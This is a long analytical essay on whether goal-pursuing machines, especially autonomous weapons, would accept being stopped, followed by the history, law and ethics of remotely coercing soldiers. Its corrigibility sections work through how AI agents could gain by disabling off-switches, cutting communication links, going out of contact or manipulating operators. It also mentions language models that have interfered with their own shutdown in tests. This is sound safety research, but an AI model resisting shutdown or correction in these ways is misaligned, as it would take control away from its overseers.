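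President Trump's June memorandum bars suppliers from disabling or secretly changing military AI. According to undisputed evidence in the California case, a deployed Claude model already met this rule, since Anthropic could neither shut it down nor alter it. When a new version arrives, the main safeguard is the department's own testing. But the memorandum's rule doesn't require a company to sell the next version, so a force that relies on one supplier's model needs a replacement ready before any dispute with that supplier.

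## Would a machine that pursues goals accept being stopped?

At a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone that had "killed" its operator for getting in its way (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023). The drone's task was to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human had the final say on each attack. Training had taught the drone that destroying the sites was the preferred result, so it responded to a refusal by attacking the operator. After further training not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using, according to PolitiFact.

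None of this had happened. On 2 June the Society added a note saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. Hamilton said in a statement quoted by The War Zone that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, "real or simulated", but that it wouldn't need to run the experiment to realise the outcome was plausible.

The story is therefore not evidence of how any real drone behaves. The reasoning still deserves study because it requires only a machine that picks whichever action scores best. The machine doesn't have to malfunction or feel the anger and fear that usually drive rebellious machines in fiction.

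### Why a stop costs points

Suppose the drone earns one point for each missile site it destroys. There are ten sites, and the operator will refuse permission for three. An obedient drone scores 7, while one that kills the operator first scores 10. If the designers deduct five points for killing the operator, that option scores 5, but the drone can still score 10 by destroying the tower that relays the operator's orders. If they penalise that too, the drone still has other options, such as flying behind a hill where no order can reach it.

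Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues argue in *Corrigibility* (2015) that penalties of this kind don't solve the problem, because the machine still has a reason to search for anything the penalties don't cover. They compare such penalties to a refrigerating element added to a toaster that burns bread. It would be better to build a machine that has no reason to search.

The drone in the story gains from killing its operator or cutting the link only if it can fire without the operator's approval. If it needs a "go" before firing, doing either leaves it with no way to earn more points. A semi-autonomous weapon, which needs approval for every attack, therefore has a reason to stay in contact, though it may also have a reason to present targets in whatever way gets them approved. A supervised weapon, which carries on unless somebody intervenes, could gain from losing contact.

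### The Off-Switch Game

A machine might also leave its switch alone because being stopped tells it something useful. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U, which may be positive or negative. It has three options:

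- act at once, bypassing the human, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it (worth U) or switch the robot off (worth 0)

A human who judges perfectly allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], where E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. Without the human, the robot can get at most max(E[U], 0), by choosing the better of acting and switching off. Waiting is never worse than this, because the human blocks the action when U is negative. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

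Suppose a munition has found what looks like a troop carrier. Attacking is worth +10 if it is one (probability 0.7) and −20 if it is a bus (probability 0.3).

- acting at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
- waiting for a perfect human: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

A munition that aims to serve its commander gains 6 by letting the commander stop it. Now let the human make the wrong choice at rate e, whichever kind of vehicle it is. Waiting is worth

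7 × (1 − e) − 6 × e = 7 − 13e

which falls below 1 once e passes about 0.46. The human can be only slightly better than a coin toss and still be worth waiting for.

This is encouraging, but it depends on the munition being very uncertain. If it is 99% sure that the vehicle is a troop carrier, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so acting is better once the human errs more than about 2% of the time. Sometimes a machine should rely on its own judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But a weapon that is wrongly 99% sure would make the same calculation just when somebody needs to stop it.

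When the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve, the gain from waiting has a simple form:

gain = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here μ is the average of U and σ is its spread. The human is more likely to allow the action when U is higher, and s is how steeply that chance rises with U on average. The last term, c, is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. If the human presses the switch at random, s is zero and waiting can only lose value, because being switched off carries no information about whether the action was a good idea.

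Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that a robot with too much uncertainty has a strong incentive to ask the human but becomes too inefficient to be useful. The game covers a single decision, and the human is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, collect the information itself and then decide.

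Soares and colleagues had already raised a deeper objection to relying on uncertainty, which is that programmers may wrongly specify how the machine learns what people want. If they tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction, it may conclude that drugging people is the best method and resist anyone who tries to switch it off. Similarly, a weapon that learned its commander's wishes from records of past attacks might infer that the commander values destroyed vehicles and treats caution as an error.

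### Machines that learn from being interrupted

Machines can also learn to avoid being stopped by trial and error, without any model of what the operator wants. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns 1 point for fetching a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside. Going outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owners wanted the boxes fetched.

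Whether this happens depends on how the machine learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep a running estimate of how valuable each action is in each situation. They update it by adding the points just earned to an estimate of what will follow. Q-learning bases the estimate of what will follow on the best available action, even if a human forces the machine to do something else. Sarsa uses the action the machine actually takes next, so forced stops lower its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong prove that a Q-learning machine ends up behaving as though nobody will interrupt it again, and that a small change to Sarsa has the same effect.

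The proof for these two methods assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and a machine that never stops exploring. A munition that has hit the ground can't return to an earlier situation or keep exploring. The stop also has to fail sometimes during learning, so that interruptions don't prevent the machine from exploring. Under one of the paper's schedules, with its constant set to 1, a button press would still fail one time in 100 after the machine had been in the same situation 10,000 times. That failure rate would be acceptable in a simulator, but not on a range with live warheads. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether their approach extends easily to policy search, a family of methods that adjust behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action.

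In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) tested the problem in a small grid world. Their simulated robot earned 10 points for each step on a goal square and lost 1 for each step elsewhere. A simulated human occasionally walked past a red button and pressed it, which put the robot under remote control and moved it away from the goal. The robot could go to the button and disable it. It trained for 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each.

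| When the human pressed the button | Points in a trial | Did the robot disable it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 9,967 | No |
| Only after training | 5,655 | No |
| During training | 9,945 | Yes |

The robot that trained without interruptions lost more than 4,000 points once they began, but it never disabled the button because it had never learned that doing so helped. The robot that was interrupted during training discovered this by accident, and it lost only 22 points by detouring to the button.

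This robot used Q-learning, so the result seems to contradict Orseau and Armstrong's proof. This is probably because their proof treats an interruption as a change in the machine's own actions. If the machine instead registers an interruption as an event in its environment, like the rain in the warehouse example, the lost points can still affect what it learns.

To fix this, Riedl and Harrison fed the interrupted robot simulated sensor data, so that it seemed to keep earning points. The robot then left the button alone, but this wouldn't work reliably on a machine that could inspect and change its own code. For a weapon, finishing all learning before deployment is simpler. The weapon then can't learn from interruptions in combat, but developers still have to check what it learned from any aborts they simulated during training.

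### How much should obeying a stop be worth?

Soares and colleagues call a machine "corrigible" if it tolerates or helps with attempts to correct it or turn it off. It also must not deceive its programmers, should repair or at least report broken safety measures, and must make sure that any machines it creates can be corrected too. This last requirement would matter for software that launches or directs other drones.

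They studied a machine that earns its usual points unless somebody presses a shutdown button, in which case it instead earns a fixed number of points, c, for shutting down. Choosing c is difficult. Suppose a drone earns 10 points for completing its mission, and there is a 50% chance that its operator will stop it. The drone can take a route with poor radio reception, which uses 1 point's worth of fuel but reduces the chance of a stop to 10%.

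- normal route: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c = 5 + 0.5c
- poor reception: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × c = 8.1 + 0.1c

If c is below 7.75, the drone does better by avoiding the stop. If c is above 10.25 and the drone can raise the chance of a stop to 90% by giving up 1 point, it will do so. It might, for example, aim at a hospital so that the operator calls off the attack. The safe range is therefore 7.75 to 10.25, and it narrows as the drone loses fewer points by interfering. If the drone loses only 0.1 points by either kind of interference, the range shrinks to about 9.8 to 10.0.

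Setting c at exactly 10 makes the drone indifferent to whether anyone stops it. This idea goes back to *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), which gives the example of a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against people. An ordinary AI would have a reason to take control of the guard or the explosives, but an indifferent one wouldn't.

However, a drone that is indifferent to being stopped also has no incentive to keep the stop mechanism working. It has no incentive to report a failed receiver, and it will fly behind a ridge to save a little fuel even if no command can reach it there. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements, and they pointed out that defining a safe shutdown is itself hard.

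### Thornley's shutdown theorems

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) examines whether these difficulties apply to a much wider class of machines, including those that don't add up points. A machine in Thornley's model can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. He proves that the machine will try to prevent the press if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause the press if it prefers what happens after one.

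The proof assumes that the machine's preferences are consistent. If it ranks A above B and B above C, it also ranks A above C, and adding options does not change how it ranks the existing ones. The machine must also favour a higher chance of a better result, treat equally good results as interchangeable, and plan by predicting its own later choices. Finally, it must care only about the consequences of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself.

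This result doesn't apply to a machine that has no preference about whether the button is pressed, but Thornley argues that a machine discriminating enough to be useful will often have one. He also proves that patient machines will sacrifice something now to influence whether the button is pressed later, and that more patient machines will sacrifice more.

The patience that makes an autonomous weapon useful on a long patrol can also give it a reason to resist being shut down. Suppose a weapon can earn 1 point a minute for the next 100 minutes, and can give up 5 points now to interfere with its shutdown button, cutting the chance of being shut down at the start by ten percentage points. If it values all those minutes equally, interfering gains it 10 points on average, more than the 5 it gives up. If it values each minute 10% less than the one before, the gain is worth only about 0.9 points,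 so it leaves the button alone. But it would also value a target an hour away at less than 0.2% of one in front of it, which makes it useless for a long patrol. *The Law of Stop* (2026) also concludes that the properties that make a machine useful can strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button.

Thornley's results don't apply to a machine that can't influence its shutdown button. His example is MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind. It presumably has no information about the possibility of being shut down and no way to influence it, so its preferences don't affect whether someone can stop it.

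In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the theorem leaves out the effect of being asked to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat whatever it finds in the street, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down also warns the machine that carrying on could do great harm. If the machine cares at all about human preferences, it may then prefer to stop, and it may well care whether it has interfered with the button. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that how a machine would behave under most possible goals reveals little about how it will behave under its actual goals.

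Thorstad is writing about machines that could wipe out humanity, and the objection is more convincing for them than for weapons. A general-purpose AI may have learned a lot about what people value, whereas a munition trained only to hit vehicles may have nothing in its software that represents an operator's reasons, in which case a stop command is just an event that ends the scoring. Some language models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, although Thorstad considers this weak evidence about what machines would do in a catastrophe.

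One proposed solution is to train machines to have no preference between longer and shorter periods of operation. According to Thorstad, Cullen and colleagues did this in small grid worlds in 2026. But longer operation is often useful, and a munition trained this way would have no reason to save fuel to search for another hour.

### Nayebi's ranked goals

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, abandons the attempt to put everything into one score. Nayebi first proves that no single score can meet all of Soares and colleagues' shutdown conditions in every setting where shutting down earns nothing, some catastrophes earn points, and the machine can permanently replace its own score with a higher one. Few weapons could replace their own score, so the proof is more relevant to general-purpose AI.

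The alternative has five separate scores, in order of importance: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for failing to wait. With weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, for example, a machine that acts without approval changes its first score from +1 to −1 and loses 20 points. It could gain at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 points from telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task combined.

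Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, a machine with these goals waits for approval, leaves the switch working and tells the truth. If the machine has learned its scores imperfectly, the chance of a violation grows in proportion to the error. With the weights above and a mid-range setting for the caution score, a combined error of 0.01 means the chance of a violation is at most about 3%.

The guarantee for a series of decisions is much weaker than it first appears. It requires each safety margin to be larger than

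2 × W × γ / (1 − γ)

where γ is how much the machine values the next step compared with the present one, and W is the sum of the weights when the task score can't exceed 1. But one of the margins can't be larger than the fourth weight, which is less than a quarter of W. This means that γ has to be below 1/9, so the machine must value each step at less than a ninth of the one before. Thornley's trade-off between patience and shutdown therefore returns. A machine that met this condition could hardly plan a patrol, unless each step were very long.

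A more basic problem for autonomous weapons is that Nayebi's machine asks before every action, which makes it semi-autonomous. If jamming cuts it off from its operator, it stays safe by waiting.

Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every possible machine and environment, whether a machine that an enemy has tampered with will ever break the rules. Such a program could also solve the halting problem, the provably impossible task of determining whether any given computer program will eventually stop. But engineers can check a limited number of steps. This is another argument for limiting a munition's flight time, since they then have to check its behaviour only until its fuel runs out. They would still need a good enough model of the battlefield to check it against.

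### Hurried operators and forged commands

In the Off-Switch Game, waiting has no downside and the human knows what is good. Neither is true in combat, where operators can misread a screen and have only seconds to decide.

Needless stops are the operator mistakes that make waiting unattractive. In the troop-carrier example, if the operator never stops a good attack, waiting is no worse for the munition than acting alone, even if the operator misses every bad attack. With 30% doubt, the operator could needlessly stop up to 86% of good attacks before the munition did better by ignoring the operator. With 1% doubt, the limit is 2%.

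The more reliable a weapon is, the harder it is to make it accept being stopped. Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong target once in 1,000 engagements, and its operator stops 95% of those attacks but also 2% of the correct ones. If a correct attack is worth +10, a wrongful one −20 and a stopped one 0, acting alone is worth 9.97 on average and accepting stops 9.79, so the weapon does better by ignoring its operator. If a wrongful attack instead counts as −1,000, acting alone is worth 8.99 and accepting stops 9.74, so the weapon does better by obeying. Developers who want a reliable weapon to accept correction therefore have to give wrongful attacks a very large negative value before anyone knows which mistakes it will make.

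Enemies can also weaken a machine's incentive to accept being stopped. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that the human has no incentive to lie when sending the robot a message. An enemy does have one, and a forged stop carries no information about whether an attack is wrong, so it has the same effect as lightning. For the munition with 1% doubt, forged stops in just over 2% of attacks would make ignoring all stops the better choice, even with a perfect operator. A delay that let the same share of targets escape would also make ignoring stops the better choice.

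Authentication restores the value of a genuine command, and in Orseau and Armstrong's design a digitally signed message can trigger the interruption. But the weapon's planning software should not decide whether to obey a signed command. A separate receiver, like the one in a ground robot's emergency stop, works regardless of what the software has calculated.

Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a machine that would resist being stopped if it could, because a machine smarter than people might find a way around whatever barrier prevents it. This is a good reason not to rely on barriers alone for a very capable AI. The argument is much weaker for a munition that can only steer, search and dive, and whose software has no connection to the circuit that disarms it.

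### Which weapons could have a reason to resist

A weapon has an incentive to avoid being stopped only if three conditions hold: some of its available actions affect whether the stop works, it chooses actions based on their learned or predicted results, and being stopped makes those results worse. Most weapons in service don't meet at least one of these conditions.

| Weapon | How it chooses what to do | Incentive to avoid a stop |
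|---|---|---|
| Mines, anti-circling torpedoes and munitions that home on radar | Fixed responses to a clock or sensor | None |
| Patriot and Aegis in automatic mode | Rules for classifying and engaging tracks | None, since their options don't include interfering with the crew's controls |
| Drones that recognise and follow a target by camera | Image-recognition software and steering | None from following the target |
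| Drones that plan routes for the best chance of success | Comparison of predicted results | Possible if the predictions count an abort as a failure |
| Drones trained by trial and error on missions that operators sometimes abort | Whatever earned most points in training | Possible if they can affect the link |
| AI agents that plan missions and control communications | Broad planning with many possible actions | Strongest, if only completing the mission counts as success |

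A weapon can be impossible to stop without having any such incentive. The Molniya drones without antennas, for example, can't receive stop commands. Low ground hides a drone from enemy radar but also from its operator's radio, so the route planner may cut the link by accident if it counts only survival. If it also counts aborted missions as failures, it has an incentive to prefer routes where nobody can call the drone back. Observers on the ground couldn't tell which kind of planner had cut the link.

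Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, warn diplomats that autonomous weapons may actively resist shutdown. They imagine a unit with orders to "defend at all costs" that ignores a recall because it contradicts those orders. This could happen with a machine that plans how to carry out its orders, but they give no example of a real weapon doing it, and there is no public record of one. Their general warning doesn't apply to weapons that follow fixed rules.

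Developers can test for the problem before a weapon leaves the simulator. They could run the same missions with aborts switched on and off, and compare how often the weapon ends up out of contact. If it loses contact in 5% of missions without aborts and 15% with them, the possibility of being stopped is changing its behaviour. A few hundred missions of each kind would be enough to detect a difference that large. Developers would need to repeat the test after every software update. The simulator would also need to let the weapon interfere with its communications link, because otherwise the test can't show whether it would do so.

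## May the mechanism be applied to a human soldier?

Developers can choose how much weight a munition's software gives to obeying a stop command, but nobody can set a soldier's values in the same way. A force that wants to stop its own soldiers from a distance has to frighten them or act on their bodies or equipment.

An army can control its soldiers by threatening to kill those who leave their posts, fitting them with a lethal device that somebody else can trigger, or briefly taking over their controls to save their lives. Many armies have used the threat. Remotely triggered devices appear almost entirely in terrorism and fiction, but one type of fighter jet has a well-tested system for taking over the controls.

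### Blocking detachments in the Red Army

Soviet blocking detachments stood behind the front line to stop soldiers who retreated without permission. Troops of the NKVD, Stalin's secret police, did this from the start of the German invasion in 1941. In July 1942, as German troops advanced towards Stalingrad, Stalin's Order 227 ("Not a Step Back!") required every army to have such detachments.

Soviet figures suggest that the detachments mostly rounded men up, contrary to the popular picture of machine-gunners shooting anyone who turned back. Between 1 August and 15 October 1942 they detained 140,755 soldiers who had left the front line, according to Military Review's *The Truth About Barrage Squads (Part 2)*. They shot 1,189 of them (0.8%), sent 2,961 to penal units, and returned 131,094 (93%) to their units or to transit points. The execution rate was higher in the first months of the war.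 An NKVD memorandum in Bukovsky Archive's *Wartime Arrests & Executions* (2017) records 657,364 detentions by 10 October 1941 and more than 10,000 executions, or about 1.5%.

The 1942 figures come from a website quoting a published collection of security-service documents, and both sets of figures originate with the organisation that did much of the shooting. Neither set would include men whom officers shot without recording it. But even if the true number of executions in 1942 was five times the recorded number, the detachments would still have returned more than 20 men for each one they killed.

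Some who served under Order 227 defended it. Marshal Rokossovsky, a leading Soviet commander, wrote that returning panicking men to their trenches saved their lives and those of the men who had stayed, according to Gateway to Russia's *Is it true that blocking detachments executed retreating Soviet soldiers*. The Russian historians Matishov and Afanasenko find that most soldiers and commanders fighting near the Don viewed the order positively, though people living under Stalin had good reason to hide any objections.

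### What the threat did in battle

The most detailed evidence on whether such threats work comes from Lyall and Zhukov (2023), in *Fratricidal Coercion in Modern War*. They combined Soviet personnel records with the postings of 25,079 secret-police officers and followed 1,048 divisions month by month. They assumed that soldiers faced more coercion in divisions with more of these officers. Doubling the number of officers went with three changes:

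- the missing made up 1.4 percentage points less of the division's monthly losses
- the dead made up 0.52 points more
- the share of soldiers receiving medals for bravery, normally 16.5%, fell by 0.34 points

Lyall and Zhukov translate this into two fewer missing soldiers and three more deaths per division each month. They appear to have made a slip by applying the percentage points to the number of missing and the number of dead. The points are shares of everyone who left the division's rolls that month, roughly 1,200 soldiers. Applied to that total, the same estimates give about 17 fewer missing and six more dead.

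This result favors coercion more than the one they report. Most soldiers whom Soviet commanders listed as missing had been captured, and more than half of all Soviet prisoners died in German captivity. Some of the men who stayed in the line out of fear may have been safer there than as prisoners.

It is unclear how much of this the secret police (NKVD) caused, because they sent more officers to divisions where they probably expected soldiers to flee. The result for deaths is the least reliable, because only it did not hold up when Lyall and Zhukov accounted for divisions influencing each other.

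Two divisions that fought side by side near Leningrad in October 1941 suggest how coercion could raise deaths. The 168th had 57 NKVD officers and the 90th had one. In the 168th, 34% of recorded losses were deaths and 4% were captures. In the 90th, 19% were deaths and 20% were captures. The 168th held together and counter-attacked, whereas the 90th had largely collapsed by September. But the 168th's commander had repeatedly ordered attacks without first shelling the enemy, even when guns were available and his junior officers thought shelling was necessary. Lyall and Zhukov think he could accept such losses because his soldiers had so few chances to escape.

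They found a similar pattern in 526 battles between 1939 and 2011. Armies with blocking detachments had fewer soldiers go missing but more killed and wounded, and their losses were higher relative to the enemy's.

### Killings of Russian soldiers since 2022

Russian soldiers call the killing of their own comrades "zeroing out". There is strong evidence that Russian commanders in Ukraine do this, but much weaker evidence about how often they do it or use drones for it.

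The best source is the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (2026). Investigators interviewed 85 deserters from the Russian forces, most of whom had served across seven Ukrainian provinces and Russia's Kursk region. Sixty-one said they had experienced, witnessed or known of violence or unlawful detention by commanders. They described orders to shoot soldiers who withdrew without permission, and the similarity of their accounts led the commission to suggest that violence against subordinates is widespread and systematic. However, the 61 include men who knew only of a beating, so not all of them witnessed killings. Deserters also have a reason to portray the army they left as brutal. Russia did not answer any of the commission's 39 written requests.

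In *Russia soldiers tell BBC they saw fellow troops executed on commanders’ orders*, a BBC investigation reprinted by The Namibian, a soldier called Ilya said he watched a commander shoot four men who had fled the front line and refused to return. Another, called Dima, said he saw an execution carried out on his commander's orders. The Russian government replied that it treats its personnel with "maximum care" and investigates alleged crimes.

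The Russian news outlet Verstka documented more than 100 killings in *They don't give a fuck who they kill*, the widest collection of cases. The investigation draws on interviews, complaints to prosecutors and messages from soldiers' families. Meduza's *Zeroed out* (2025) reports that Verstka identified 101 servicemen as suspects. Some of the larger claims remain unconfirmed, including one conscript's statement that a commander's snipers had shot 60 of his comrades in two years. Mediazona (2024) collected similar appeals from soldiers, including one from a man who said his battalion commander was killing soldiers who refused to join assaults with 90% losses.

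Two government bodies also describe such killings, but they add little independent evidence. The UK Home Office cites existing reports, and *Informal punishments*, from the EU's asylum agency (EUAA), relies on Verstka for its account of executions.

The evidence on drones comes mainly from one unit, the 139th Assault Battalion. Several of its soldiers said commanders used drones to drop grenades on men who refused to attack or were too badly wounded to get out. One said the drone operators acted at gunpoint. Verstka found such drone attacks less common than shootings. A soldier from the airborne forces dismissed the idea as nonsense. The UN commission's findings on violence against Russian soldiers don't mention drones.

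Battlefield video is the weakest evidence because both sides use it as propaganda. According to Censor.NET's *Russians used drone to eliminate their accomplice, who was going to surrender*, a video posted online shows a Russian drone killing a Russian soldier as he ran to surrender to a Ukrainian brigade. It is hard to tell from such a clip who was flying the drone. Russian state television once broadcast blurry footage of a soldier shooting a comrade and called the men Ukrainian, but journalists obtained a sharper copy that showed signs the men were Russian (Meduza, 2024). A Russian general has accused Ukraine of shooting its retreating soldiers and sending drones after those who surrender, according to hirado.hu's *Ha menekülnek, hátba lövik, ha megadnák magukat, drónokkal végeznek saját katonáikkal* (2026). He said Russia had videos of reprisals, but there is no independent confirmation.

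If the accounts from the 139th are accurate, its commanders had a remote-kill mechanism that required no device on the soldier. The mechanism also removes an old limit on coercion, which was the difficulty of watching soldiers. A Soviet blocking company needed about 100 men, and the NKVD couldn't keep watch on the 90th Division once its soldiers had scattered into the forests, but a single drone crew can follow individual soldiers through open country.

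The testimony also suggests how commanders would use a kill switch if they had one. According to Verstka's witnesses, the main motive for the killings was money. Commanders sold exemptions from combat, demanded bribes and took soldiers' bank cards, and killed some of those who wouldn't pay.

### Attackers with a second detonator

Groups that organise suicide attacks have sometimes given a handler a way to set off the attacker's explosives in case the attacker is captured, hesitates or refuses. The evidence usually comes from security services or captured members of the group, so most individual cases are uncertain.

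The most disturbing example is the school siege at Beslan, in southern Russia, in September 2004. On the first day, explosives worn by one of the female attackers went off. Nur-Pashi Kulayev, the only attacker Russia captured and tried, said that the group's leader had detonated them by remote control because the women objected to taking children hostage. Others thought the explosion was an accident. If Kulayev was telling the truth, the leader used the device to kill an attacker over an objection that was right.

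A second trigger can also go off by mistake. According to Russian security sources, a woman preparing to attack Moscow on New Year's Eve 2010 was killed before she could carry it out, when her phone company sent a text message to the phone wired to her explosives. Her handler was supposed to set them off by text.

A soldier has described something similar in the Russian army. He told Verstka that near Chasiv Yar he once saw commanders send a man into an assault with a grenade inside his vest. The pin was out, and only pressure on the safety lever kept the grenade from exploding if he fell. This is one man's account of one incident, and the grenade had no remote trigger.

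### Implants and brain interfaces

No army is publicly known to have fitted its soldiers with a lethal device that somebody else can trigger. Military research on implants has mostly aimed to treat injuries or let people control machines. DARPA has funded brain implants for paralysed patients, and one volunteer used hers to fly a simulated F-35. In 2018 the agency began a programme to develop brain interfaces that healthy service members could use without surgery. It hoped the interfaces could help operators control several drones at once.

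Some medical implants could already kill if someone misused them. An implanted defibrillator shocks the heart when it beats dangerously fast, and doctors adjust the device by radio. In 2008 American researchers showed in a laboratory that an attacker within a few centimetres could make one model deliver a shock. Doctors had already turned off the wireless function of Vice President Dick Cheney's defibrillator as a precaution.

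A lethal implant would have all the problems of a weapon's kill switch, with a person's life at stake each time. An enemy who had the codes could kill every soldier with an implant. Accidents would also be a danger. If an army gave implants to 10,000 soldiers, and each implant had a 1 in 100,000 chance of going off by mistake on any given day, about 36 soldiers would die each year even if no commander ever triggered one.

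### The F-16's ground-collision system

The US Air Force began installing an automatic ground-collision avoidance system on its F-16 fighters in 2014. Pilots can fly into the ground because they lose track of which way is up, concentrate too hard on a target, or pass out in a tight turn. The system continuously predicts the jet's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot.

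The system waits until almost the last moment, so that it doesn't interfere with pilots who are flying low on purpose. Suppose a jet is diving at 30 degrees and 250 m/s, and can curve upwards with a net acceleration of four times gravity. It needs about 210 m of height to level out, which it would otherwise cover in about 1.7 seconds. The system therefore has to act a little over 1.7 seconds before impact, plus the time it takes to roll the jet upright. (The inputs are illustrative.)

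A pilot who disagrees can cancel the manoeuvre with a switch on the control stick. The system is most useful when the pilot is unconscious and can't do this. In 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 went into a supersonic dive. The system pulled the aircraft out while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Its developers credit it with saving more than ten pilots.

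Taking over a pilot's controls is dangerous if the pilot can't easily take them back. Software on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and did so again after the pilots pulled up. Two aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. The crews had a way to disconnect the system, but Boeing hadn't told pilots about the software before the first crash. An override is therefore much easier to justify if the person knows about it and can cancel it.

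### What the law allows

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits states from taking life arbitrarily, even in a national emergency. States that keep the death penalty may carry it out only after a final judgment by a competent court, and Article 14 guarantees a fair hearing. An officer who kills soldiers for retreating, whether with a pistol, a drone or an implant, denies them the trial the Covenant requires.

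Armies have sometimes executed deserters after a trial. American law still allows a court martial to sentence a deserter to death in wartime, although the last soldier executed for desertion was Private Eddie Slovik in 1945. Such trials can go badly wrong. In 2006 Britain pardoned 306 soldiers it had executed during the First World War for desertion, cowardice and similar offences. Some of them probably had shell shock.

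Soldiers keep their right to life when they enlist. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court held that the right to life protects British soldiers serving abroad, though the judges said courts should be very cautious about questioning decisions made in combat. In 2017 appeals judges at the International Criminal Court held that members of an armed force can be victims of war crimes by their own side. That case was about the rape and sexual slavery of child soldiers, so it is less clear how far the ruling applies to executions.

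The law permits deadly force in some emergencies, such as when a soldier is about to murder a prisoner and nothing less would prevent it. Such emergencies are a better argument for a remote-kill mechanism than desertion is. In March 2012 Robert Bales, an American staff sergeant, left his base in Afghanistan at night and killed 16 civilians. But the mechanism would have helped only if somebody had known what he was doing. A lock on his rifle could have protected the villagers without killing him, although an enemy who could jam or trigger such locks might disarm a whole unit.

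Customary law also requires soldiers to disobey manifestly unlawful orders, meaning those that are obviously illegal, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, rules out obedience as a defence in such cases. A device that killed every soldier who disobeyed would punish people for doing what the law requires.

### Consent under military authority

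A soldier's decision to volunteer for an implant may not be fully free. Soldiers accept many things that civilians can refuse, including some compulsory vaccines, and it is hard to say no to someone who controls your promotion and your next posting. For this reason, Patrick Lin, Maxwell Mehlman and Keith Abney don't rely on consent alone in *Enhanced Warfighters* (2013), a study of drugs, implants and other ways to improve soldiers' abilities. They also ask whether an enhancement has a legitimate military purpose, is necessary, and respects the soldier's dignity.

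The F-16's system does well on these tests because it protects the pilot, the pilot can cancel it, and nobody can use it as a punishment. A lethal implant does badly, since it is hard to call necessary when an army can arrest a deserter, and it treats the soldier like equipment that is destroyed if it stops working.

Consent raises a further problem. A volunteer in a medical trial can usually withdraw at any time, which protects people who didn't understand the risks or whose circumstances have changed. But the purpose of the implant is to prevent withdrawal. A recruit would also be agreeing to be killed for disobeying orders that nobody has given yet, from commanders the recruit hasn't met. Ordinary enlistment also limits a soldier's freedom to leave, but a soldier who refuses an order can still explain the refusal to a court.

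Later work has looked more closely at the soldier's rights and judgement. *Soldier 2.0* (2016), by Heather Dinniss and Jann Kleffner, examines enhancements under human rights law as well as the law on weapons. In 2020 the French defence ministry's ethics committee accepted research on enhancing soldiers but opposed changes that would undermine their free will or their control over the use of force. A soldier with an implant that punished disobedience could still judge an order to be wrong, but would die for refusing it.

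### The best case for coercion

Desertion endangers the people who stay. Suppose 100 soldiers are holding a river bank. Each has a 10% chance of dying if they all hold, and a 40% chance if they all run and the enemy overruns them. But a soldier who slips away while the others hold has only a 5% chance. If they all run for this reason, about 40 die instead of about 10.

A threat can solve this problem. If deserters also face a 6% chance of execution, leaving becomes slightly more dangerous than staying. All 100 soldiers might reasonably vote for such a rule beforehand, and if it works, nobody has to be shot. This is essentially Rokossovsky's argument, and it is a serious one. Lyall and Zhukov describe a similar effect, in which visible punishment convinces soldiers that their comrades will stay too.

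Now suppose the order is to join an assault that kills 90% of those taking part, which is the rate the soldier quoted by Mediazona described. Running away is still safer unless deserters face about a 90% chance of execution. A sensible order therefore needs only a modest threat behind it, and arrest and prison might well be enough. A threat of almost certain death is necessary mainly for orders that are nearly suicidal, and those are the orders that soldiers have the best reasons to question. (All these figures are illustrative, and they assume that soldiers care only about surviving.)

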